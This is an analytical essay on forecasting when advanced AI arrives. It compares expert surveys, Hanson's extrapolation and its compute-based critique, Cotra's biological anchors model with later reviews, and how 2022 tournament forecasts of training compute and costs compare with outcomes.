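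Selection bias may also affect the dates experts give. In a separate analysis of older predictions, AI Impacts argues that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field, which would make experts' dates too early. It found that researchers working on general AI gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, though greater expertise could explain some of that difference. AI Impacts expects selection bias to matter only to the extent that people rely on personal judgement instead of an explicit procedure, but it thinks most AI predictions rely heavily on judgement.

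The dates therefore look more like impressions than the results of a stable calculation, although individual respondents may have had careful models that can't be seen in an average. There is little basis for moving the 2047 date earlier on the assumption that respondents underestimated hardware progress, because nobody knows what growth they assumed and the wording of the question changed the result by decades.

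### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year series of forecasts by leading AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Surveying the same panel repeatedly makes it easier to tell whether people have changed their minds or a new sample holds different views.

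The superforecasters have a strong record, but mostly on other subjects. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most qualified by finishing a year in the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Others did well on Good Judgment Open, a public website for geopolitical forecasts. They stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. This is some evidence of general skill, but it doesn't show that they can forecast progress in chips.

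The Institute revised its first report after critics found an error in how it had treated a question about scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Respondents had to predict other people's judgements, and a forecast of how many people will later say that progress was rapid is different from the probability that it will be rapid.

The panel's forecasts of time horizons show more clearly how fast people expect AI to progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), panellists forecast AI's time horizon on software tasks at 80 percent success. The best AI at the time of the survey had a time horizon of 1.5 hours.

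| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' two answers imply a sharp slowdown. The increases from 1.5 to 3.4 hours and from 3.4 to 8 hours are each about 1.2 doublings. The panel had existed for 18 months by the end of 2026, so the experts expected the first increase to take no longer than that. They expected the second to take at least three years. Superforecasters expected a similar increase to take between one and two years, and the public expected it to take about ten.

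The medians for the two questions may come from different people, so the slowdown may not reflect any one expert's view. An expert who did expect a slowdown might have thought that investment in compute would level off or that algorithms would improve more slowly, or might have been cautious about a distant date. The reason affects how the expert should respond to new data on hardware, since faster growth in compute would support an earlier date much more strongly if the expert had expected investment to level off than if the concern was algorithms.

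## Turning a sense of past progress into a date

The economist Robin Hanson distrusts the dates AI researchers give, partly because those dates change when someone rephrases the question. He also thinks people are overconfident about anything abstract and far away, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. So he asks researchers about past progress in their own subfield, which they have watched for years, and calculates a date from their answers.

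### Hanson's method

Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, introduced the method in 2012 after returning to a conference on probability in AI, a field Hanson had worked in until 1993. The question is how far a subfield has come in 20 years, as a share of the distance from where it started to human-level ability. Hanson guessed 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration, and a few others with 20 years in the field roughly agreed. If a subfield has covered a share *f* of the distance in *T* years, then at a constant pace:

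years left = *T* ÷ *f* − *T*

An answer of 10 percent leaves 180 years to go and an answer of 5 percent leaves 380, hence Hanson's "two to four centuries."

Hanson kept collecting answers until 2017, mostly from people he met at conferences and talks. Melanie Mitchell said 5 percent for analogical reasoning, and Claire Cardie said 20 percent for natural language processing. Aaron Dollar said less than 1 percent for robotic grasping, though with noticeable acceleration. Boi Faltings said programs for solving constraint problems had passed human ability before the 20 years began.

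In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), AI Impacts applied the same arithmetic to about 15 of these answers and to its own 2016 survey, which asked machine learning researchers how far their area had come since they started working in it. The group counted the years from 2020 and assumed that progress continues at its past average rate and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

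| Whose answers | Number of answers | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

The 372-year figure comes from an answer of 5 percent in 2012, which implies 400 years in total, minus the 20 already past and the 8 between 2012 and 2020. In the 2016 survey, people who named machine learning as a whole as their area gave answers implying 32 years, while those in narrower areas gave answers implying 44. The first estimate should not be shorter than the second, since the whole field could hardly reach human level before its parts do.

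Researchers with more experience in a subfield tend to give estimates that imply later dates, and accelerating progress could explain why. Suppose a subfield is at 10 percent of human-level performance, and its performance doubles every five years. It will reach human level in about 17 years. Someone who joined 20 years ago has seen performance rise from 0.6 to 10 percent, so Hanson's formula gives 192 more years. Someone who joined five years ago has seen it rise from 5 to 10 percent, so the formula gives 90 more years. Both dates are much too late, and the first is worse because it averages in the slow early years. AI Impacts also considers another explanation, that newcomers overrate the progress they have seen.

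Estimates of the total work required can also grow as people make progress, because, according to *The AI Progress Paradox*, they see the full size of a problem like human-level AI only as they solve parts of it. Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier, so that respondents wouldn't redefine it around whatever had gone well. This fixes the definition of the field, but respondents still have to guess how far away human-level ability is.

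### A forecast that requires 10^76 FLOP

Mark Xu published the best-known objection to Hanson's extrapolation in 2021, based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. The extrapolation assumes that progress continues at its old pace, but researchers achieved that pace while the computing power available to them grew about a thousandfold in 20 years. Xu therefore worked out what 372 more years of such growth would mean.

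The price of computation had historically fallen tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 372 years that makes 48 tenfold falls, so a dollar would buy 10^48 times as much. If the budget for the largest training run grew with the world economy, at 3.5 percent a year, it would rise by a factor of about 10^5. Xu took GPT-3, at roughly 10^23 FLOP, as the largest run at the time:

10^23 × 10^48 × 10^5 = 10^76 FLOP

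Xu left out the rising share of the economy that goes to AI, which would have made the total larger still.

Cotra's highest estimate for all the computation in evolution is 10^52 FLOP, which is 24 orders of magnitude less than 10^76. Evolution produced human intelligence without engineers trying to design it, so it is hard to see why people would need so much more. Ordinary computers couldn't have performed 10^76 operations even with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth, because physics sets a minimum energy for each irreversible step. Xu and Shulman therefore reject the 372-year estimate.

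Their objection is weaker against shorter estimates. The 142-year result implies about 10^43 FLOP, which Xu calls more arguable but still extremely high. An answer of 10 percent in 2012 leaves 172 years from 2020, and the same steps give about 10^48 FLOP, near the top of Cotra's range. The results of 32 and 36 years have a different problem, because they extrapolate from years when spending on the largest models was rising too fast to continue for three decades.

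Xu and Shulman conclude that researchers' sense of progress must speed up as inputs grow, with the last few orders of magnitude adding much more than earlier ones. They compare humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are less than ten times smaller. Most people would probably rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90 percent of the way to human level, even though chimpanzees appeared after more than 99 percent of evolution's timespan. The analogy makes late acceleration plausible, but it doesn't provide a date, and one pair of species is weak evidence about how machines will improve.

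Xu also uses savings to illustrate the arithmetic error. Suppose someone puts $1 in an account that grows 10 percent a year and wants to reach $10 billion. The account takes 217 years to reach $1 billion, but only 24 more to reach $10 billion. A saver who regards $1 billion as a tenth of the way, and multiplies the time so far by ten, will expect to need 2,174 years in total, nine times too long. The estimate is right if the saver counts factors of ten instead. Since $10 billion is ten factors of ten from $1, a tenth of the way is $10, which takes 24 years to reach, and multiplying by ten gives about 240 years.

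The saver can make this error even when they know the exact balance, because the error is in the multiplication. Similarly, a researcher might be right that a field has covered 5 percent of the distance and still expect it to cover the rest in 30 years. Hanson's formula rules that out because it is based on a constant pace.

### How people extrapolate exponential growth

People also make this kind of error without a formula. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) define exponential growth bias as the tendency, when judging exponential growth intuitively, to treat it as closer to linear than it is.

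Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the classic experiments in 1975. Their subjects saw five successive numbers, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and continued the series by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in one experiment, 90 percent of participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

Wagenaar and Sagaria described the answers with a simple model. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people extend it as if the factor were:

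α × e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account, and α is a general tendency to give large numbers. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, reports that for most subjects β was about 0.20 with tables of numbers and 0.04 with graphs. The series above has b = 1 and reaches 22,026 five steps later. With β at 0.20 and α at 1, a person would estimate about 400.

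Timmers and Wagenaar then gave 35 students in Utrecht series that fell instead of rising. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and about a quarter of the students who predicted future values got them right. People might therefore judge chip progress better from the falling price of a fixed computation than from the rising amount of computation a dollar buys. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers tested 128 psychology students and found that more data did not help. Students who saw seven points along a curve gave answers about a third as large as those who saw three points along the same curve.

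The bias also appears outside the laboratory. In US household surveys from 1977 and 1983, Stango and Zinman found that households that made larger errors on a question about interest rates borrowed more and saved less. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose almost in a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7 percent. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83 to 91 percent of subjects expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, and then underestimated it themselves.

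Some of this evidence is disputed. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, objected that nobody had told subjects the series were exponential, so there was no single correct answer. The simplest polynomial through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 reaches only 2,625 four steps later, while the exponential curve reaches about 8,100. Wagenaar and Timmers checked whether their students had been fitting such polynomials, and found that this could explain answers based on three data points but not those based on five or seven. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argues that a seminal study of how laypeople extrapolate exponential growth is seriously flawed, though researchers increasingly cite it. The bias doesn't depend on any single study, but the exact values of β deserve little weight.

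AI researchers should do better than these subjects, because they know that compute grows exponentially and usually plot it on a logarithmic scale. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each extrapolated 20 graphs of an epidemic. They badly underestimated growth on linear scales but came close on logarithmic ones. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found less bias among those who knew more mathematics. But *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of this research, cites studies that found the bias even in people with advanced mathematical education.

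AI researchers probably make little of this error when they forecast compute with a chart and a calculator. Hanson's question instead asks for their impression, without these tools, of 20 years of progress in something that has no unit. That is closer to the conditions in which people do badly. Nobody seems to have tested AI researchers on this kind of question, so the laboratory results make an error towards late dates plausible but don't show how large it would be.

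### Twenty years of growth in about four

A thousandfold increase in 20 years is about 41 percent a year. At the recent fivefold annual growth in training compute, the same increase takes much less time:

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 4.3 years

If compute grows fourfold a year, a thousandfold increase takes 5.0 years. A forecaster could therefore keep Hanson's estimate of 5 to 10 percent progress for each thousandfold increase but assume that each increase takes less time. With fivefold growth a year, two to four centuries would become 43 to 86 years. But the forecast would still require the same enormous amount of compute. If a thousandfold increase covers 5 percent of the distance, the whole distance is 60 orders of magnitude, and nobody could pay for fivefold growth for 86 years. The calculation is more useful for adjusting a forecast that expects human-level AI after one or two more thousandfold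 increases.

Even then, the two growth rates have to describe the same thing. The thousandfold figure is a rough estimate of the growth in computation available to AI researchers, mostly because hardware became cheaper. The fivefold figure is for the largest training runs, which grew mostly because budgets did. If price-performance keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, as it has recently, a thousandfold increase would take 17 years. At the long-run rate of 30 percent a year, it would take 26. Someone whose forecast depends on what an ordinary research group can afford therefore has little reason to change that forecast.

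This correction also requires that the original forecast was based on the old rate of growth. Hanson's was, at least implicitly, because it was based on progress from 1992 to 2012. A researcher who joined the field in 2018 and answered in 2023 had seen only the faster growth, so applying the same correction to their answer would count that growth twice.

Fast growth in computing power also has to last until the target date. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines a model of AI progress with OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, which imply slower growth. This delays the projected arrival of AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033.

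Above all, progress has to depend on compute. One reply to Xu and Shulman is that it may not, because researchers with unlimited computing power might still not know how to build human-level AI. If progress depends mainly on ideas that take people years to find, someone can expect 372 more years of research without also expecting 10^76 FLOP, because compute could stop growing in the meantime. But then fivefold growth is no reason to expect an earlier date either.

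Hanson can't easily use this reply. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, Hanson looks for a common cause behind the similar rates at which hardware and algorithms have improved. Hanson has suggested elsewhere that researchers always have plenty of ideas for algorithms but need better hardware to explore most of them. If so, faster growth in compute should also bring better algorithms sooner. Hanson has also described the remaining centuries as some 20 doublings of the world economy, and so seems willing to accept that human-level AI needs vast growth in inputs. That position is consistent, but it doesn't explain how evolution produced human intelligence with so much less.

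Capability may also rise only with the logarithm of compute. A fixed chess program, for example, needs exponentially more computation to keep gaining rating points at a steady pace. If AI in general works this way, researchers who saw steady progress while compute grew exponentially perceived it correctly. Their percentages already measure progress in orders of magnitude, as the second saver does, and faster growth in compute would shorten the wait proportionally. A thousandfold increase in compute would also produce only a fairly modest gain, which a good new algorithm might match.

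Taken literally, though, 5 percent progress for three orders of magnitude of compute again implies a total of 60 orders of magnitude. If human-level AI needs no more computation than evolution did, then either Hanson's respondents set the percentage too low or later orders of magnitude will bring more progress than earlier ones. Either way, if compute is what limits progress, the implied date is well before 2392.

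## Building compute into a timeline model

To say how much earlier than 2392, a forecaster needs an estimate of the compute that advanced AI requires. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, produced the best-known one. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, and looked to biology for clues about how much computation it takes to produce intelligence. The aim was to estimate when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI, which in this model happens when:

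spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ FLOP required with 2020 methods

Cotra's model compares the effective compute of the largest training run anyone would pay for, which grows every year, with the amount needed to train transformative AI. The amount needed is fixed but unknown, so Cotra gave it a probability distribution. Suppose the largest run in some year could reach 10^33 effective FLOP, and 30 percent of the distribution lies at or below that amount. The model then gives a 30 percent chance that transformative AI is affordable by that year, though actually building it could take longer.

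### How much compute AI might need

Cotra's distribution combines six hypotheses. Three of them imagine a neural network that runs on about as much computation as a human brain, and they share one formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central estimate is that the model would use 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain. Existing designs scaled up to use that much computation would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She then uses a scaling law to estimate the number of data points needed for training, with a median of about 22 trillion.

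The horizon length is roughly how much experience, in subjective seconds, a model needs before it gets useful feedback. For a language model that predicts the next word, it is about one second. Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis covers one to 1,000 seconds, with a middle value of 32:

10^16 × 32 × 2.2 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^30 FLOP

That is close to Cotra's median of about 10^31 for short horizons. Every thousandfold increase in the horizon adds three orders of magnitude to the estimate, and her median for long horizons is about 10^38. She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A model could probably learn to handle customer service calls from short examples. But transformative AI might need abilities that evolution shaped over generations lasting years, and training those could require equally long episodes.

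The other three hypotheses are the lifetime, evolution and genome anchors. The lifetime and evolution anchors mark the low and high ends of Cotra's range, and the genome anchor assumes an AI model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra gave these three anchors a combined weight of 25 percent, with 20 percent for short horizons, 30 percent for medium and 15 percent for long. Epoch AI explains that the last 10 percent covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low, so the timeline model can never give a probability above 90 percent.

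David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, criticized this averaging of rival hypotheses in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. Averaging the six distributions gives a wider spread of dates the further apart the hypotheses are. If the hypotheses were independent measurements of one quantity, a statistician would weight each by its precision and get a much narrower result. The anchors are closer to competing theories than to measurements, so using the wide distribution seems more honest, but its median depends heavily on weights that Cotra chose by judgement.

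### From the requirement to a date

Cotra projected each factor on the left side of the condition separately. She put the cost of the largest training run at $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the leading economy. She estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis. The table combines these inputs from 2025 to 2040, using a halving time of 2.5 years for algorithms.

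| Input | Doubling time | Doublings by 2040 | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 2.5 years | 6 | 1.8 |
| Spending on the largest run | 2 years | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Algorithmic gain | 2.5 years | 6 | 1.8 |
| Total | | 19.5 | 5.9 |

Growth of 2.5-fold a year is about 0.4 orders of magnitude, so an increase of six orders of magnitude would take 15 years. At recent rates, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together these give 15-fold growth a year, or roughly 1.2 orders of magnitude, and the same increase would take five years.

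On Cotra's assumptions, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Algorithmic gains since 2020 multiply that by four, to 1.6 × 10^27 effective FLOP. By 2040, the largest training run costs $181 billion and uses 1.2 × 10^33 effective FLOP. This calculation omits Cotra's ceilings on all three factors, which slow growth a little by 2040 and much more after that.

Comparing each year's effective compute with the full distribution gave a probability of about 8 percent by 2030 and 46 percent by 2050. The median therefore fell shortly after 2050, and Cotra rounded it to 2050. She also ran a conservative and an aggressive version. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the probability by 2036 as 2 percent in the conservative version, 18 percent in her best guess and 45 percent in the aggressive version.

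Some inputs had much more evidence behind them than others. Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was Hernandez's AlexNet study, in which the compute needed for the same result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimize directly for a benchmark but not for something nobody has built yet. She expected many readers to want to change this assumption.

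### What moves the date

Changing one input at a time shows how each affects the year when effective compute reaches 1.2 × 10^33 FLOP, the level Cotra's own inputs give for 2040.

| Change | Year reached |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| FLOP per dollar doubles every 1.5 years | 2037 |
| Largest run in 2025 costs $10 billion | 2037 |
| Algorithms become three times as efficient every year | 2033 |
| Training compute and algorithms both grow at recent rates | 2030 |

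Much faster progress in chips brings the date forward by only about three years. Faster algorithmic progress has a bigger effect, partly because tripling every year is far faster than Cotra assumed.

Changing the requirement matters more. With Cotra's growth rates, effective compute reaches her short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP in about 2035 and her long-horizon median of 10^38 in 2053, or later once spending reaches its ceiling. The gap is at least 18 years, and the lifetime and evolution anchors are even further apart. The distribution of requirements therefore accounts for most of the spread in the model's dates. The spread also depends on the growth rate, since the two medians would be only six years apart at 1.2 orders of magnitude a year.

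The requirement also dominates because Cotra treated it as uncertain and used single values for most other inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argued in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it should have treated price-performance and algorithmic efficiency as distributions that change over time. With his own inputs, he got a median of 2036.

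Forecasters who disagree with Cotra about growth can also get later dates. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the tournament organizers replaced some of her inputs with the superforecasters' median forecasts, and the probability of transformative AI by 2050 fell from 46 to about 20 percent. The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, so the drop must come from their lower forecasts for spending and computation per dollar.

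In August 2022, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) lists the reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with a lower bar for transformative AI. She had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, but now thought that automating most machine learning research would be enough. If AI made that research ten times faster, the last ten years of work would take one. A model for this narrower job could be smaller and could probably learn it from shorter examples.

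Cotra also no longer thought that the first transformative models would have to learn new skills efficiently, which had been her main reason for expecting long horizons. She gave explicit weight to the idea that language models scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. Further down her list, she cited the extra research that rising investment would pay for, the continued success of scaling, and some surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks.

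Cotra had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or nearly ten. At her growth rates, correcting this moves the forecast about two and a half years earlier. She still assumed that computation per dollar doubles every two and a half years. Most of the ten-year shift in her median therefore came from lowering her estimate of how much compute is needed. Someone who saw only the two medians might easily have changed their own forecast in the mistaken belief that chips were improving faster than expected.

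One of Cotra's updates went in the other direction, toward a later date. DeepMind's Chinchilla study had found that developers could get better results from the same compute by training smaller models on more data. Cotra's method fixes the size of the model from the brain and then calculates how much data a model of that size needs, so using more data per parameter raised the compute requirement. A reader objected that learning how to train models more efficiently can hardly make AI harder to build. The objection is a good one, because developers can still use the old method. The update makes sense only if AI has to be as large as a brain and trained with the most efficient ratio of data to parameters, and there is little reason to be confident of either.

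### Two later verdicts on the model

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concluded that Cotra's report had got most things right. Spending and price-performance were close to her forecasts, but algorithms improved by about 200 percent a year instead of the 30 percent she had forecast. Alexander thinks this is the main reason her median forecast, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late.

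Alexander also argues that the biological anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same median. This is true of the weights Cotra chose, but the compute requirement still matters. If every anchor were a thousand times too high, removing some of them would not reveal the error, and at her growth rates the median would be nearly eight years too late.

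Cotra's horizon describes the examples a model learns from, while METR's time horizon describes the tasks a finished model can complete. Astral Codex Ten also overlooks this difference when it rules out the anchor of a few seconds because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and still isn't AGI. Language models learned mostly by predicting the next word, with a horizon of about a second, and they can now do work that takes a person many hours. If anything, that makes short horizons more plausible and lowers the estimated compute requirement.

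John Crox, whose work Alexander drew on, made a more direct test in 2025 with Davidson's model. Davidson had kept Cotra's comparison of the supply of computing power with the amount required. But in Cotra's model, AI has no effect on growth until it is transformative. Davidson assumed that AI would automate some work before then, which would attract investment and speed up research.

Davidson therefore needed to estimate the compute required for partial automation as well as for full automation. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimates that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value. At Cotra's rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, crossing that gap would take ten years. Davidson's full report, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy),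 gives a median of three years because growth speeds up as AI takes over more of the work.

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model. The first updated the growth of training compute and algorithms, which moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The second revised the compute required for full automation, starting from Crox's estimate that AI at the end of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research and development. This lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP and, on its own, moved the date to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028.

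The lower requirement moved the date by about eight years, and the faster growth, part of which came from algorithms, moved it by about five or six. The lower requirement was also the less certain of the two changes. Crox had little hard evidence for the 2.5 percent figure and considered anything from 1 to 10 percent plausible.

### Can anyone know the requirement?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks this whole way of forecasting is unsound. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that when AI arrives depends on how much compute is available, how fast people learn about intelligence and algorithms, and how much compute AI requires at a given level of that knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available compute, but they know almost nothing about how much AI requires, and Yudkowsky thinks that is enough to invalidate the date they forecast.

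He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if everyone knew the law was exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the disaster would happen without knowing today's minimum.

Yudkowsky also denies that the brain is a good guide to how much computation is needed. Most neurons fire fewer than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel. A chip can perform billions of steps one after another, which lets it solve some problems with far fewer operations. Evolution has also had little time to refine the parts of the brain behind general intelligence. Someone who really understood intelligence could therefore build a mind that uses less computation than a brain, and each insight along the way would reduce the amount needed.

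Moravec's forecast is Yudkowsky's main example. Moravec estimated in 1988 that a brain performs about 10^13 operations a second, and that supercomputers would match it by 2010. They did in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Others in the discussion thought Yudkowsky had been unfair. The passage they found in Moravec's book predicts when the hardware would be available, first in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and then in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Moravec seems to have expected intelligent machines around 2028. On that reading his forecast doesn't look bad at all, but it still shows that a good hardware forecast can leave the date of AI uncertain by decades.

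Carl Shulman, who also objected to Hanson's extrapolation, replied that compute deserves the most attention because it has changed the most. The compute available for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few. Researchers also use more compute to run more experiments and find algorithms that would have been useless on older machines. Shulman would include labor and time in a forecast, but would put most of the modeling effort into compute.

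Computer chess provided some evidence about the relative contributions of hardware and software. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, compared the program that won the 1995 world championship with a modern one. Modern software would have let a team win in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have let it win for well under a thousandth of the cost. On this measure, hardware contributed more. But no realistic amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program up to the 2015 standard, so software looks far more important when the target is 2015 performance. Critics of Shulman made the same point about AI in general, arguing that 1990s methods would not produce a modern chatbot on any computer.

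The chess results therefore don't settle how much compute matters relative to ideas. Shulman has a better argument, which works even for someone who knows very little about the requirement. Suppose a person thinks it lies somewhere within the next 20 orders of magnitude and has no idea where, so that each order of magnitude gets a 5 percent chance. The probability of reaching the requirement in a given year then depends on how fast effective compute is growing:

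- at Cotra's 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, it is about 2 percent;
- at the recent 1.2, it is about 6 percent;
- if only price-performance kept improving, at 0.17, it would be less than 1 percent.

Yudkowsky's joke law has the same structure. Someone who didn't know the minimum IQ could not predict when the disaster would happen, but would have good reason to worry more if the minimum started falling three times as fast.

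Yudkowsky is right that the model can't identify a specific year. Cotra moved her median by ten years in 2022, mostly without new data on compute, which supports his point. But not knowing the compute requirement doesn't make the whole exercise worthless. Cotra's model already includes a falling requirement, so a fall is less of a problem than it sounds. The disagreement is over whether the requirement falls steadily or in sudden jumps. Astral Codex Ten reports that no insight of the kind Yudkowsky expected has overturned the trends so far, although the forecast was still too late, as he had said it would be.

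In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the report: setting limits on timelines. The evolution anchor works well as an upper limit on the compute needed, which is how Xu and Shulman used it in their objection to Hanson, even if nobody knows how much less people will need.

Researchers have since tried to estimate the requirement from the performance of AI systems. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, the basis of its interactive model, uses scaling laws to estimate how much training a model would need before even an ideal judge would need a long passage to tell its writing from a person's. A model that could imitate an expert convincingly for the length of a scientific paper could presumably do much of the expert's work. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound, since AI might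 transform the economy without imitating people so well. The choice of length is a judgement, much like Cotra's choice of horizon. Lifland and colleagues instead base the requirement on measured time horizons, so they can revise it whenever a new model comes out.

These methods make the requirement easier to check against events, but they also make it harder to correct for hardware later. A brain-based requirement stays the same when AI improves, while one fitted to the latest models already reflects the compute used to train them. If those models turn out better than expected because of a larger training run, the forecaster may both lower the requirement and raise the growth rate, moving the date earlier twice for the same increase in compute.

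## Past forecasts of computing power compared with what happened

A timeline model needs a forecast of how much compute developers will have, and enough of these forecasts can now be checked to test whether people underestimate hardware. In 2022 many people did, some by a factor of ten, but their largest errors were about how much developers would spend rather than how fast chips would improve. Several other well-known forecasts were too high.

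### The 2022 tournament

The fullest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. They refined their forecasts with a team over four stages and could win prizes for good written arguments (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They had far more time and reason to think than survey respondents.

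Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered each question about compute. Five or six of those experts specialized in AI, too few for the organizers to analyse separately.

Participants forecast the cost of compute for the largest AI experiment, the price of processing speed on a widely used chip, and the efficiency of training on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' medians with the inputs to Cotra's model. The table's last column adds what has happened since.

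| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | about $390 million in 2024, $490 million in 2025 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2 years, from 2025 to 2040 | 8.4 years | under 7 months |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years since 2023 |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | under 8 months |

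The 2024 cost is for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September of that year. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With a value near the middle of each range, the cost is:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

That is 11 times the superforecasters' median. Using the low end of all three ranges gives $130 million, still well above the superforecasters' 95th percentile of $70 million.

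The forecast of growth was further off. The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that training costs will double every 8.4 years and that the largest run in 2050 will cost about $300 million. Epoch AI reports that costs grow 3.5-fold a year, which means they double in under seven months. xAI passed $300 million in 2025 with Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million chip-hours, which would cost about $490 million to rent. A second estimate, based on the depreciation of the chips and the price of electricity, gave the same figure.

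The forecast for 2024 had probably come true before the tournament closed. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and later estimates of the cost start at about $40 million. Participants couldn't have known this, since OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023. ChatGPT, which set off much of the later spending, came out a month after the tournament ended.

The forecasts for 2030 are harder to excuse. In 2023, Cotra pointed out in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that both superforecasters and experts had expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, so a company could already have paid for such a run in 2022.

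### Why the forecasts were so low

Each team summarized its reasoning in writing, so the errors are unusually easy to trace. The errors in chip price forecasts came mostly from old data. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty figures. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article mentioned in the question, and most of them predicted future prices above what buyers were already paying. A forecaster could make this mistake even with a sensible view of how fast chips improve.

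Teams also argued that progress could slow because of the faltering of Moore's law, physical limits, scarce materials, and a possible war over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's chips. These concerns can't explain the error in forecasts for 2024, though they are reasonable ones for 2050.

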